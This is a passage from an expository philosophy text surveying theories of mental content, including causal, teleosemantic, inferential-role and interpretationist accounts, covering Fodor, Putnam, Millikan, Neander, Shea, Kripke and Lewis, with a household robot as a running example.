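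But we can reinterpret the rest of the sentence too. If "has a tail" means "belongs to something with a tail", and "has horns" means "belongs to something with horns", the inference is just as good for cow parts. The relation in* compensated in the same way for letting n1 denote the mug. Fodor can't easily rule out this reinterpretation by appealing to causes, because tails and their owners are as hard to separate causally as cows and cow parts. His reply also lets inference help settle what a non-logical word means. He had resisted this because people draw different inferences, and he feared that no two people would ever share a belief.

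### Unicorns and "not"

People can think about unicorns even though no unicorn has ever caused anything. Fodor's theory is about laws, so he can say that unicorns would cause the mental symbol UNICORN if there were any, just as a law about a substance might hold before anyone had made the substance. But this conflicts with his 1990 requirement that a symbol's referents actually cause some of its occurrences. He can keep the requirement and explain UNICORN some other way, or drop it and lose whatever it contributes to the rest of the theory.

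Laws cannot explain how a symbol stands for Vulcan, a nonexistent planet that astronomers once believed in. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, laws relate properties, not individuals. This seems to be a problem for existing individuals too. The robot's n1 stands for one particular key, and no law connects a symbol with a particular key.

One could treat UNICORN as short for a complex symbol built from HORSE and HORN, symbols that horses and horns do cause. That seems plausible for unicorns, but it requires a definition for every empty word, and Fodor was generally sceptical of definitions.

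Logical words pose a different problem, because negation, an abstract function that swaps truth and falsehood, cannot cause a symbol to occur. Tarski's clause for "not" does not help, because it applies only once we know which symbol in the agent's head means "not". Causal theorists usually accept this and suggest that logical words get their meaning from their role in reasoning. That is consistent with Fodor's causal account, which gives only sufficient conditions, but it means that the account supplies only part of what a truth definition needs as input.

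### Putnam's objection to the counterfactuals

The theory depends on what would happen if cows, or horses, did not cause COW. In the lecture *A Theory of Reference*, Putnam argued, using English words as examples, that such questions have either no definite answer or the wrong answer for the theory.

Soldiers cause people to say "soldier", and so do people who pretend to be soldiers. On Fodor's account, "soldier" means soldier only if soldiers would still have this effect if pretenders stopped having it. But as long as the word means soldier, people who claim to be soldiers will get others to use it. The least far-fetched way for pretenders to stop having this effect is for the word to change its meaning, and then real soldiers would stop having it too. So the dependence is symmetric. Fodor could point to a world in which people never fall for an impostor, but Putnam thought such a world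 too different from ours to be the relevant one.

This is a serious objection for words like "soldier". Mary's horse is an easier case for Fodor, because slightly better night vision would prevent the mistake. The theory may work best for things we recognise by sight.

Putnam also imagined that someone coins "superbillionaire" for a person with at least a hundred billion dollars. There are five or six of them, they hide the extent of their wealth, and nobody around them uses the word. No superbillionaire causes anyone to say "superbillionaire", but the word still refers to them. Fodor could exempt words that have definitions from his causal account. Putnam answered that we would have to interpret a language before we could tell which of its words have definitions, whereas Fodor wanted to explain the reference of each word without first interpreting the rest. Putnam thought that if the exemption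 applied to Mentalese instead, Fodor would have to fall back on his doctrine that all concepts are innate, which Putnam found preposterous.

Putnam's last objection concerned the word "cause". If a cause is anything that contributes to an effect, then the past behaviour of English speakers causes people to say "cat", since the word would not exist without it. Cats would not cause "cat" without that history, but the history would still contribute to uses of "cat" if the word meant something else. This asymmetric dependence runs in the opposite direction to the one Fodor needs, so "cat" would refer to the past behaviour of English speakers.

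Fodor must therefore mean "cause" in the everyday sense, in which we blame a pressure cooker's explosion on its stuck valve and ignore the absence of holes elsewhere in the pot. Putnam argued that this sense depends on our interests, and that being interested in something requires being able to think about it. Fodor replied that geologists also talk about causes. Putnam agreed but concluded that even geology presupposes a human point of view. If Putnam is right, Fodor's reduction is circular, though content is no less respectable than the things geologists study, such as erosion.

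The dependence itself raises a related charge of circularity. COW is some neurochemical event in Mary's brain, and it is not obvious why a horse could trigger that event only because cows can. The natural explanation is that COW means cow and Mary takes the horse for a cow. But this explanation assumes the meaning that the dependence is supposed to explain. Fodor can reply that his conditions mention only laws and their relations, however those relations are explained. This answers the charge that the conditions are circular, but leaves him without a reason to expect that anyone's brain meets them. *Setting Asymmetric Dependence Straight* rejects Fodor's view that we need consider only hypothetical thinkers who satisfy his conditions, and argues that the relevant laws do not show the required dependence in actual cases.

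Robert Rupert's Best Test Theory (1999), which covers only natural kinds, relies on what has actually caused a symbol rather than what would cause it. A symbol refers to the kind that has triggered it in the largest share of the thinker's encounters with that kind. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a symbol occurs in four of six encounters with one kind, three of three with another, and one of four with a third. It refers to the second kind, though the first has caused it more often. But a child may think of pigs every time someone asks what animal goes "oink, oink", and only sometimes when she sees a real pig, in which case the theory implies that her symbol PIG refers to the question.

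### Twin Earth and wide content

Suppose a spaceship takes you to Putnam's Twin Earth while you are asleep, and you wake up next to a glass of XYZ. You would believe, wrongly, that there was water in the glass. Your double would have a true belief about the same glass. Philosophers call content that depends on a thinker's surroundings wide, or broad, content.

A causal theory makes this unsurprising, since H₂O has caused your symbol WATER and XYZ has caused your double's. But the theory can't rely on laws alone, because XYZ would cause WATER in you as readily as H₂O does, and neither connection depends asymmetrically on the other. In 1990 Fodor also required that what a symbol means must actually have caused some of its uses. This excludes XYZ, because you have never encountered any. If he dropped the requirement to accommodate unicorns, he would lose this way of excluding XYZ.

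The requirement does not obviously exclude the reading "H₂O or XYZ", because every sample of H₂O is also a sample of H₂O or XYZ. Dretske accepted a reading of this kind for someone whose planet has both liquids but who learned the word from only one. The problem also arises with real substances. Jadeite and nephrite are different minerals, but people once could not tell them apart and called both "jade". If either had lost its power to cause JADE, the other would have lost it too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that on Fodor's theory JADE could mean neither mineral. It could not mean jade in general either, because JADE's connection with jade in general and its connections with the two minerals depend on each other.

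If content is wide, an investigator cannot determine an agent's beliefs from even a complete description of its internal states. She also needs to know what the agent has interacted with. The two robots with identical memories in different houses could have different beliefs, if they have beliefs at all.

You and your double would reach for the glass in the same way, so Fodor concluded in the 1980s that psychology should not classify mental states by their wide content. Lynne Rudder Baker objected that, by Fodor's own account, other sciences routinely classify things by their relations. In her view, his arguments either fail to rule out wide content or rule out every other relational property too.

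*Fodor's New Theory of Content and Computation* (Brook and Stainton, 1997) describes *The Elm and the Expert* as Fodor's attempt to reconcile computational psychology with the purely causal theory of content he held by then. Fodor argued that a science of actual people can ignore atom-for-atom doubles. That is a reasonable policy for psychologists, but it is less reassuring for anyone who studies machines, because a machine's internal state is easy to copy into another machine.

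### Did the project fail?

In a philosophy blog post, *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, Gualtiero Piccinini recalled being told by three philosophers with connections to Rutgers, Fodor's university, that people there took the failure of psychosemantics for granted. He thought that Fodor, Dretske and others had made real progress.

Frances Egan, one of the three, did not remember any claim about what people at Rutgers believed. For all she knew, Fodor still thought his theory worked. She herself argued that no naturalistic relation proposed so far picks out contents as fine-grained as those we assume mental representations have. The relations that hold between a mental state and cows also hold between that state and undetached cow parts, or cow stages (temporal slices of a cow's life). She did not think minor changes to the theories would help.

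Daniel Weiskopf agreed and concluded that Quine had been right. He commented that the rabbit chapter of *The Elm and the Expert* responded to Gary Gates, who in his view made a good case that neither Fodor's solution nor its most plausible variants work. The only way forward he knew of was to make strong and arguably non-naturalistic assumptions about which properties can figure in the relations that determine content.

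Dan Ryder was willing to make such an assumption. Protons attract electrons, he observed, and nobody thinks we might just as well say that undetached parts of protons do. Causal explanations in every science favour some ways of dividing up the world over others. If none were better than any other, there would be nothing objective for mental representations to refer to, and that would not be the fault of psychosemantics. This seems a good answer to a sceptic, but it relies on the natural properties that Lewis used against Putnam. What COW means would then depend partly on which properties are natural, and not on causes alone.

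Eric Thomson, another defender, thought that information was necessary for content but not sufficient, and that neuroscience would have to supply the missing details. The visual system seems to keep track of whole objects. People with the disorder simultanagnosia see only one object at a time, so studying them might show what the brain treats as one object. Josh Weisberg doubted that vision could distinguish a rabbit from a collection of undetached rabbit parts, and Thomson admitted he wasn't sure it could. Thomson also wondered whether the distinction matters for perception, since nobody would notice if one were swapped for the other.

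Thomson's question is fair, because a field contains a cow exactly when it contains undetached cow parts. As with the swap of the key and the mug, the truth condition of Mary's belief stays the same, so failing to separate cows from their parts is much less damaging than failing to separate cows from horses would be. It was still a failure for Fodor, who wanted a content for each word. Ken Aizawa, who had been part of the original conversation, knew of no major advance since 1993. Ryder disagreed, but the newer work he cited builds on biological functions rather than asymmetric dependence.

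## Accounts that fix content by function or by inferential role

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping helps explain why animals have hearts, so biologists count pumping as the heart's function and the noise as a side effect. A failing heart still has this function, though it no longer performs it. This distinction between having a function and performing it encouraged philosophers who wanted to explain false belief. If the symbol COW has a function that involves cows, perhaps it fails to perform that function when a horse triggers it on a dark night.

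Philosophers call theories that explain content by functions "teleosemantic". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), most of them use a historical notion of function, on which a part's function is whatever earlier parts of the same type did that led natural selection to favour them. Recent selection can override ancient selection, so a penguin's flippers do not have the function of flying. Functions can also come from learning, which helps explain symbols for things like refrigerators, which are too recent for evolution to have produced symbols for them.

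### Indicators that learning recruits

Dretske added functions to his theory of information in 1986 and developed the idea in *Explaining Behavior* (1988). A state cannot indicate something false, just as smoke cannot mean fire where there is no fire, but it can have the function of indicating something and fail to do so. In Ryder's example, a car's designer chose the fuel gauge because it indicates the fuel level. Indicating the level is therefore the gauge's function, and if the needle sticks at "full" as the tank empties, it misrepresents the level.

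In an animal, learning can take the designer's place. Suppose a rat has an internal state that occurs when a lamp is lit, and that pressing a lever brings food only while the lamp is lit. Through these rewards, the state comes to cause lever-pressing because it indicates that the lamp is lit. On Dretske's account, the state now has the function of indicating this and therefore represents it. If a reflection later triggers the state while the lamp is off, the state will be false.

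It is hard to say exactly what a state has the function of indicating. Dretske discussed a sea bacterium that can live only where there is little oxygen. It contains tiny magnets that pull it towards magnetic north and so down into the sediment, where oxygen is scarce. A bar magnet held nearby can draw it upwards into water with enough oxygen to kill it. The magnets have then misrepresented if their function is to indicate where oxygen is scarce, but they have worked correctly if their function is to indicate the local direction of magnetic north. Selection favoured them for both, since they indicated where oxygen was scarce by indicating magnetic north.

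The same question arises for the rat's state, which might represent the lamp or only the pattern of light on the rat's retina. In 1986 Dretske suggested that a creature represents the distant thing only if it can keep learning new ways to detect it, so that no fixed list of signals could be the content instead. But this would imply that innate perceptual systems never misrepresent anything, and he later seems to have dropped it as a general requirement.

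### The frog and the fly

A frog darts out its tongue at small, dark, moving things, which are often insects. Seeing one puts the frog's visual system into a state that triggers the tongue. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander agree that the history of selection determines what this state represents, but they disagree about what that is.

Millikan starts from the mechanisms that respond to the state, which she calls its consumer. Her procedure has three steps:

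1. Ask what the consumer did in the past that led selection to preserve it. The frog's prey-catching mechanisms provided frogs with food.
2. Look at the occasions when the consumer succeeded, and ask what the state had to correspond to if we are to explain the success. There had to be food in the place where the frog aimed its tongue.
3. That condition is the content. The state means that there is frog food there.

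The state does not have to be reliable. A beaver splashes its tail on the water to warn others, and a splash can mean danger even if many splashes are false alarms, as long as diving for cover helped beavers survive often enough. Millikan's procedure also covers signals that have never occurred before. The length and direction of a honeybee's dance correspond to the distance and direction of nectar, so a bee can report a location that no bee has reported. Selection favoured a general rule that maps dances to locations, much as Tarski's clauses derive a sentence's truth condition from its parts.

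On Neander's theory, a state's content depends on what selection favoured the system that produces it for responding to. Selection favoured the frog's response to small, dark, moving things, so the state means that there is something small, dark and moving there. Selection cannot have favoured a visual sensitivity to whether something is nutritious, because no frog had one.

Neander argues that the state represents the objects, although the same reasoning might seem to show that it represents a pattern of light, since the frog's eye responds to objects only by responding to light. Her argument resembles Fodor's asymmetric dependence but concerns the history of selection. Selection favoured the response to the light because it was a means of responding to the objects, not the other way round.

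Manolo Martínez proposes a third content, roughly that there is a fly there. He argues that the state represents the natural kind that explains why being small, dark and moving so often goes with being food. The three contents differ in what they count as a mistake:

| What triggers the state | "There is frog food there" | "There is something small, dark and moving there" | "There is a fly there" |
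|---|---|---|---|
| A fly | True | True | True |
| A small dark beetle that frogs can eat | True | True | False |
| A dark pellet that someone rolls past | False | True | False |
| An experimenter's hand, in a frog with brain damage | False | False | False |

One objection to Millikan's theory is that it makes contents too specific. A fly that carries a disease does not help the frog, and neither does a healthy fly with a crow standing next to it. So, on her theory, the frog's state ought to mean that there is uninfected food and no crow nearby. Millikan replied that the visual system would have to be sensitive to signals carrying all this information, and no such signals exist. This answer is reasonable, but it borrows from Neander's approach by using what the producer can detect to help determine the content.

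In Paul Pietroski's story, creatures called kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that occurs in response to red. These kimu enjoy the state, so they climb a hill every morning to see the red sunrise. Selection favours the mutation because the climb keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. The state represents red on Neander's theory, but on Millikan's it represents the absence of snorf, even though a kimu might not recognise a snorf in front of its face.

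Millikan accepts that on her theory the kimu's state means "no snorf here", even though red things cause it, because she thinks a state need not represent what causes it. Otherwise, she asks, how could a tortoise think that there is food this way, when nobody can see that something is nutritious? But Pietroski pointed out that the kimu would eagerly walk over to a red flag planted among the snorf, their predators. An investigator who thought the state meant "no snorf here" would understand why the kimu have it, but would need to know about its connection with red to predict what they will do next.

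### Does Darwin care?

Fodor thought the frog example showed the whole approach to be hopeless. Suppose all flies in a pond are small, dark and moving, and nothing else there is. Then snapping at flies was exactly as useful to the frog's ancestors as snapping at small, dark, moving things. *Granny's Campaign for Safe Science* (Dennett 1991) quotes Fodor's conclusion that "Darwin doesn't care" which of these descriptions we use.

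Millikan and Neander each give a definite answer, even for this pond, but their answers differ because each is based on a different part of the same causal history. Such histories can be long. In Neander's example, a change in the haemoglobin of some antelopes increased their uptake of oxygen, which let them move to higher ground, where richer summer pasture improved their health. Selection favoured the change for all of these effects. Similarly, it favoured the frog's state because the state responded to small dark things, because it helped the frog catch them, and because they were nutritious. Fodor also objected that Millikan had only moved the question to the consumer, which might have the function of digesting flies or of digesting nutritious blobs.

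Dennett agreed with Fodor that natural selection does not determine a single content, but he considered this an objection only for someone who believes there is an ultimate fact about what the frog's state means. Others hope the indeterminacy is confined to simple creatures. Karl Bergman compares it to vagueness and argues that it does not extend to human beliefs.

Even if the frog's state has no single content, its history excludes nearly all the interpretations that a purely formal description allows. For example, it rules out reading the state as a report about a game of chess, but not as one about undetached fly parts, because any frog that swallowed a fly also swallowed those parts.

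We can apply Millikan's procedure to the household robot if we suppose that it learned to fetch things by trial and error. When someone asks for the key, the robot consults its stored sentences to decide where to go. If it has stored In(n1, n3), it goes to the chest, and such trips have succeeded when the key was in the chest. This rules out the interpretation on which In(n1, n3) means that the mug is in the drawer. But no record of successes and failures could count against the swap with in*, because that swap leaves every truth condition unchanged.

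### From frogs to Mary

In *Teleosemantics* (2016), David Papineau uses Millikan's approach to analyse monkeys' alarm calls. What a call means depends on the circumstance in which the hearers' response to it would be appropriate. He treats creatures with beliefs and desires as a special case, and explains desires first. A desire's content is the effect that selection or learning favoured it for producing. A belief's truth condition is whatever guarantees that actions based on it will satisfy the desires behind them. For example, Mary's thirst and one of her beliefs send her to the refrigerator. Going there will satisfy her desire for orange juice if there is some inside, so she believes that there is orange juice in the refrigerator.

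However, a belief leads to action only in combination with other beliefs. Mary also relies on beliefs about where the refrigerator is and whether she can open it. Papineau therefore applies his formula to whole sets of beliefs and works out each belief's truth condition by comparing the sets it belongs to. But even a full set of true beliefs does not guarantee success. In Ryder's example, all the beliefs behind someone's attempt to eat an ice cream are true, and a meteorite then knocks the ice cream to the ground. Ryder suggests that Papineau could follow Millikan and require only that a belief's truth condition be part of the explanation of past successes.

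Many human desires have no history of success, such as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of a man who wants to bury his broken iPhone under a magnolia. Papineau could reply that concepts acquire their contents in basic beliefs and desires, and that people then recombine those concepts. That would make his theory an account of primitive denotation, like Fodor's, but nobody has yet worked out the details.

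### Swampman

Davidson (1987) imagined that a chance collision of particles in a swamp produces an exact physical duplicate of him, known as Swampman. Swampman goes home, greets Davidson's friends and seems to talk philosophy, and nobody notices a difference. But he has no ancestors and has never learned anything, so his parts have no functions on a historical account. Standard teleosemantic theories therefore imply that he believes nothing. This conclusion is more extreme than the one drawn from Twin Earth, where your double at least has beliefs about XYZ.

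Millikan and Neander accept that Swampman has no beliefs and explain why it seems to us that he does. Before anyone knew any chemistry, people could have imagined water that was not H₂O, but most philosophers think there could be no such thing. Belief might likewise have a hidden nature that depends on history. Biology already has categories that depend on history, since an exact duplicate of your daughter that formed by chance would not be your offspring.

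Papineau thinks Swampman may well have beliefs. He doesn't see this as a problem for teleosemantics, because he takes it to be a claim about what beliefs are in the actual world, where there are no Swampmen. Peter Schulte objects that someone who admits there could be beliefs without functions has given up on reducing beliefs to functions.

Bence Nanay changes the account of function instead. He holds that a trait has the function of doing something if doing it would contribute to the organism's fitness, whatever the trait's history. Swampman's brain has functions in this sense, but philosophers of biology have criticised the definition heavily.

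The intuition about Swampman may come partly from how we think about consciousness. If Davidson's experience depends only on his physical state, Swampman has the same experiences. When he has a sensation of red, it presumably seems to him that something is red, which looks like a state with content. Dretske denied that experience depends only on what is inside the body, while Neander and Papineau denied that a conscious state must have content.

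The objection is weaker because, as Ryder mentions, almost everyone agrees that Swampman cannot think about Davidson's mother, since he has had no contact with her. The only disputed claim is that the same holds for all his other concepts. Swampman also differs from a copy. When a technician copies the robot's memory into a second robot, the second robot's states exist because of what the first robot's states did, so a historical theory can allow functions to pass from one to the other, as they do from parents to children.

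### Shea's theory

Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, combines function with relations between a system and its surroundings. He calls the theory "varitel semantics" because it allows for more than one sort of relation.

A system has a task function if it robustly produces an outcome and some process has stabilised its production of that outcome. An outcome is robust if the system brings it about in response to different inputs and in different external conditions. A plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes does not produce that outcome robustly, but one that also responds to light barely qualifies. The stabilising process can be natural selection, learning from feedback, or the outcome's contribution to the system's own survival. Shea also allows task functions to come from design.

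The other part of Shea's account is a relation that the system can exploit in producing the outcome. Often this is a correlation between an internal state and something in the environment. A single state correlates with many things, as the frog's does with patterns of light, small dark objects and food, so Shea selects the correlations that directly explain how the system performs its task. If the frog's task is to feed itself, the correlation with food seems to explain its success most directly. That would put Shea closer to Millikan than to Neander, so he may also face the problem of the infected fly.

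Other systems exploit a structural correspondence, in which relations among internal states mirror relations among things outside. Shea's main example is the rat's hippocampus, a part of the brain where certain cells fire when the rat is in certain places. The cells' tendency to activate one another mirrors the distances between those places, and the rat can use this to choose a route. Newman objected that some correspondence always exists if any set of pairs counts as a relation. Shea can answer that most of these correspondences fail to meet two conditions: the rat's brain must be sensitive to the relation among the cells, and the match between that relation and the layout of the place must help explain why the rat gets where it is going.

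Shea agrees that Swampman's states have no content when he first appears. Landau and Keren (2026) explain in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that, on Shea's view, these states can acquire content once Swampman interacts with his environment and learns from feedback. They add that a language model's lack of an evolutionary history need not prevent it from having representations.

Some critics think Shea's conditions for representation are so weak that too many systems meet them. For an investigator who wants to know what an agent believes, the more important limitation is that Shea sets beliefs and desires aside. He deals instead with states such as those that keep you from bumping into people on the street. He opens his book with a remark by Martin Davies that correlation and function might explain the content of such states but probably not the content of beliefs.

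### Content from inference

A belief differs from a frog's perceptual state largely in its part in reasoning. According to inferential-role semantics, also called conceptual-role semantics, the inferences that a thought enters into determine its content. Someone who thinks that it is raining may infer that there are clouds outside, and other thoughts may lead her to infer that it is raining. On this view, one would find the content of her thought by describing its place in this network of inferences.

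Gilbert Harman included perception and action in the network, along with the things in the world that people perceive and act on. Ned Block limited the role to what happens inside the body and left reference to a separate theory. Philosophers call Harman's kind of role "long-armed" and Block's "short-armed".

A short-armed role is extremely abstract. The thought that it is raining tends to cause the thought that there are clouds, but a reductive theory has to remove these contents from the description. What remains is a pattern in which a, b and c together cause d, and d and e together cause f. A set of water pipes could have the same pattern without representing the weather. The pattern is also compatible with every permuted interpretation. A long-armed theory excludes many of these interpretations because it can connect your symbol WATER with H₂O and your double's with XYZ. But horses on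 dark nights also cause the symbol COW, so Harman needs some way to decide which external connections fix content.

### The rules for "and"

Inferential role works much better for logical words. Suppose an investigator finds that an agent joins sentences with a symbol, #, and follows three rules:

1. From A and B together, infer A # B.
2. From A # B, infer A.
3. From A # B, infer B.

Assume that these rules never lead from truths to a falsehood. By rules 2 and 3, if A # B is true, so are A and B. By rule 1, if A and B are both true, so is A # B. Hence A # B is true if and only if both A and B are, which is Tarski's clause for "and". The symbol cannot mean "or", for instance. When the key is in the chest, "the key is in the chest or the key is in the drawer" is true, and rule 3 would lead from it to the false conclusion that the key is in the drawer.

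The argument doesn't refer to what causes # to occur, so it avoids the trouble causal theories have with logical words. It also doesn't depend on whether n1 denotes the key or the mug. Ryder notes that even Fodor accepted this kind of theory for logical concepts.

"And" is unusually easy, however, because the ordinary rules of inference determine its truth conditions. Rudolf Carnap showed in 1943 that they do not determine those of "not". If an interpretation makes every sentence true, no rule can lead from truths to a falsehood, so the rules do not exclude that interpretation, even though it makes both A and ¬A true. To exclude it, we have to add that some sentences are false, or look at which sentences the agent rejects as well as which it infers.

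The argument for # also assumes that the agent's rules are good. If # meant "or", an agent that followed rule 3 would be reasoning badly. An inferential-role theorist has to explain what distinguishes an agent that means "and" from one that means "or" and makes mistakes.

### Plus and quus

Saul Kripke raised this problem for addition. Suppose you have never added 68 and 57. You would answer 125, and this seems correct because of what you mean by "plus". But all your past sums also fit another function, "quus":

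x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57
x quus y = 5 otherwise

If you meant quus all along, the correct answer is 5. Your disposition to answer 125 does not settle whether you meant plus or quus, because people are also disposed to make mistakes in arithmetic. And some numbers are too large for anyone to add, though "plus" applies to them too.

Millikan (1990), in *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, uses biological function to answer Kripke. What people ought to do when they follow a rule depends on their purposes, and she argues that the most basic purposes are biological ones, which nobody has to represent. A male hoverfly, for example, intercepts passing females by making a turn:

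turn = θ − ω/10 ± 180°

Here θ is the angle of the female's image from the centre of the male's retina, and ω is the speed at which the image moves, in degrees per second. He presumably doesn't calculate with this rule. But he has a mechanism that evolved partly because it made his ancestors conform to the rule, so there is a fact about how he ought to turn, even when he turns the wrong way.

A sceptic could invent a bent rule that differs from the ordinary one only for angles that no hoverfly has ever met, so the past behaviour of hoverflies fits both. But the geometry of interception explains why the turns brought males and females together, and the bent rule's exception adds nothing to that explanation. This seems a promising way to exclude quus too, though it is harder to apply to arithmetic. Nobody's ancestors survived by adding 68 and 57, so Millikan has to show how learning can give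 people new biological purposes. If she succeeds, an inferential-role theorist can use the same idea to distinguish good inferences from bad ones, but must then answer the Swampman objection.

### Holism

Three rules are enough for "and", but no short list of inferences seems to capture COW. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore argued that this is fatal to inferential-role theories of ordinary concepts. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

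1. If a symbol's inferential role determines its content, then either all of its inferences count or only some do.
2. If only some count, they must be the ones that hold because of meaning alone, such as the inference from "bachelor" to "unmarried".
3. Quine gave strong reasons to doubt that there is a principled distinction between these inferences and the rest.
4. So all of them count.
5. What people infer from a thought depends on what else they believe.
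6. So any difference between two people's beliefs changes the content of all their thoughts.

If every inference a person would draw from a belief helps fix its content, no two people have ever believed the same thing. Suppose Mary learns that her brother is allergic to oranges. She can now draw a new inference from "There is orange juice in the refrigerator", so the content of her belief about the juice has changed. This mattered to Fodor because he wanted psychological laws. A law about people who believe that there is juice in the refrigerator is of little use if it applies to only one person, and only until her other beliefs change.

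One can resist the argument at step 2 by using psychological evidence to determine which inferences fix content. Psychologists have found that people associate concepts with typical examples, and perhaps the content of a concept depends on these. Fodor and Lepore replied that roles based on typical examples do not combine the way contents do. A typical pet is a cat or a dog and a typical fish is a trout or a salmon, but a typical pet fish is a goldfish. If the role of "pet fish" does not follow from the roles of "pet" and "fish", it is hard to see how people understand new combinations of words they know.

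The most common reply is to accept holism and deny that it does any harm. On this view, two people who both think that a puppy is black may disagree about whether dog hair is made of protein, but their thoughts are similar enough to count as the same. Paul Churchland defended this view and looked to neural networks for a measure of similarity. Fodor denied that there is a good one. Two people's networks of belief can differ in how many ideas they contain and in how those ideas connect, yet you and Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, can both believe that the sun is shining. The comparison may also be circular. To compare the connections of Mary's symbol COW with those of yours, we need to know which of your other symbols correspond to which of hers, and this is already a question about shared content.

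None of this affects "and", since people who agree about nothing else can follow the same three rules for using it. But it limits an investigator who hopes to work out an agent's beliefs from the pattern of its inferences. She could tell how the agent's states relate to one another but not, in general, that one of them is the belief that there is juice in the refrigerator.

### Two-factor theories

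Two-factor theories, such as those of Field (1977), Brian Loar and Block, treat a symbol's inferential role inside the head as only one factor in its meaning. The other factor is its reference, which some causal or functional theory has to explain. Tarski's clauses then yield truth conditions.

Field defined sameness of role by means of probability. Let P(A | C) be how likely a thinker considers A on the supposition that C. Then A and B have the same role for her if and only if, for every sentence C in her language:

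P(A | C) = P(B | C)

Suppose an agent sees a bright planet in the evening and thinks "Hesperus is visible". If she does not know that Hesperus is Phosphorus, the sight will make her much more confident of this than of "Phosphorus is visible". So the two names differ in role but not in reference. In the Twin Earth case, by contrast, your concept WATER and your double's have the same role but different references.

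The division avoids some of the trouble with holism. Mary and her brother can both have a belief that is true if and only if there is juice in the refrigerator, however much their inferences differ. "Pet fish" is also easier to explain, since it applies to whatever is both a pet and a fish. But the inferential factor in such a theory does little to rule out unintended interpretations. If the theory of reference cannot distinguish cows from undetached cow parts, adding an inferential role that both interpretations share will not help. Ryder also questions whether the inferential factor should count as content at all, given how distantly it is connected to truth.

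Fodor and Lepore asked what keeps the two factors together. If they are independent, there could be a thought with the inferential role of "4 is prime" and the truth condition of "Water is wet". A thinker could reject this thought on arithmetical grounds even though it is true, since water is wet. A two-factor theorist could answer that role and reference are not independent, because a symbol that water regularly causes will usually come to have a role suited to water. That is plausible for WATER, but the answer relies on causes to explain why the thinker's inferences fit the symbol's reference. Fodor himself allowed functional role only a marginal part in determining what a belief is about.

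## Accounts on which the best interpretation settles what is believed

Unlike Fodor and Millikan, who look for whatever gives a single state or symbol its content, interpretationists start with the whole agent. They hold, for example, that Mary believes there is juice in the refrigerator if and only if the correct interpretation of her ascribes that belief to her.

As Williams (2016) points out in *Representational Scepticism*, everyone can accept that the correct interpretation of Mary ascribes her beliefs to her, because an interpretation that leaves one out is to that extent incorrect. Interpretationists reverse the explanation and hold that Mary has a belief because the correct interpretation ascribes it to her. To avoid a circle, they have to define "correct" without mentioning what she believes.

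If they can do this, interpreting an agent is much closer to explaining the content of its states than the example of "+" suggested. A table that pairs "+" with addition does not explain why that pairing is right, whereas for an interpretationist, a list of Mary's beliefs is right simply because no other list makes better sense of her.

### Solving for Karl

Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, imagined an interpreter who knows everything about a man called Karl as a physical system and nothing about his mind. She knows the mass and charge of every particle in him, how he has moved, what light and sound have reached him, and which of these facts depend causally on which. Lewis called all this P. Given P, her task is to "solve for the rest", which has three parts:

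- Ao: Karl's beliefs and desires, with their strengths, as we would express them in our language.
- Ak: the same beliefs and desires, as Karl would express them in his.
- M: the truth conditions of Karl's sentences, with the grammar and word meanings that generate them.

Lewis asked "how do the facts determine these facts?", and used the interpreter only to dramatise that question. He was not proposing a way to find out what anyone thinks, and no real interpreter could know P, the full set of physical facts about Karl. He assumed that two Karls who were alike in every physical respect could not differ in what they believed, wanted or meant.

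He proposed six constraints on the solution:

1. Charity. Karl believes what he ought to believe and desires what he ought to desire, allowing for his history.
2. Rationalization. His beliefs and desires give him good reasons for the way his body moves.
3. Truthfulness. He and the people he talks to try to speak truly, and expect this of each other.
4. Generativity. The truth conditions of his sentences follow from a finite and fairly simple set of rules, such as Tarski's.
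5. Manifestation. What he is disposed to say normally reveals what he believes.
6. Triangle. His beliefs and desires are the same whether we express them in his language or in ours.

Lewis preferred a principle of charity requiring that some single method of learning would lead from our evidence to our beliefs and from Karl's evidence to his. A cruder principle would have Karl agree with us about everything, but Lewis's allows for mistakes. If Mary saw a full carton of juice last night and slept while her brother finished it, the charitable interpretation ascribes to her the false belief that there is juice, since we would have believed the same in her place. The principle can also allow that Mary mistakes the horse in the dark field for a cow. Anyone with her view of it might have done so, and if she then fetches a milking pail, the belief that it is a cow explains this better than the belief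 that it is a cow or a horse.

Lewis would solve for Ao first, using Charity and Rationalization and treating speech as one more kind of behaviour. Truthfulness and Generativity then yield M, and Ao and M together determine Ak. So for Lewis, the content of Karl's language depends on the content of Karl's beliefs.

The constraints come from common sense. Lewis thought they define belief, desire and meaning, so nothing counts as a system of beliefs and desires unless it more or less fits them. That people have states that fit is then an empirical claim, though he thought it so well confirmed that we take it for granted. Stich (1992), in *What Is a Theory of Mental Representation?*, cautions that people's everyday psychology might be as mistaken as the everyday physics many of them get by with, which is closer to medieval theory than to Newton's. Lewis could reply that "more or less" allows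 for a good deal of error.

### Defective members of a kind

In his *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), Lewis corrected the way he had stated the problem. In the Texas Instruments 58C, a mass-produced calculator, a certain hardware state is the state of having the number 6099241494 in register 17. Suppose a defect in one 58C means that this state no longer has its normal causes and effects. If we studied only that calculator, we would have no reason to interpret the state this way. But we would still say the number is in its register, because that is what the state is in calculators of this model.

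Lewis concluded that we should look for the scheme that best interprets the behavior of a whole kind of creature, including how its members would behave in other circumstances. To believe something is to be in a state that the best scheme for your kind interprets as that belief. If a fault makes one household robot go to the drawer whenever it stores In(n1, n3), the sentence can still mean that the key is in the chest, because it has that meaning in other robots from the same production line.

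This resembles the way a failing heart keeps its function, but it depends on what is typical of the kind rather than on natural selection. Lewis admitted that an individual's kind is sometimes unclear, and that its beliefs may then be indeterminate.

### How much the constraints leave open

Lewis accepted some indeterminacy. He granted in 1974 that the truth conditions of whole sentences do not fix what their parts mean, which is how n1 can denote the key on one interpretation and the mug on another. He also granted that several interpretations might be equally good compromises when none fits perfectly, as with a compulsive thief whose desires are confused.

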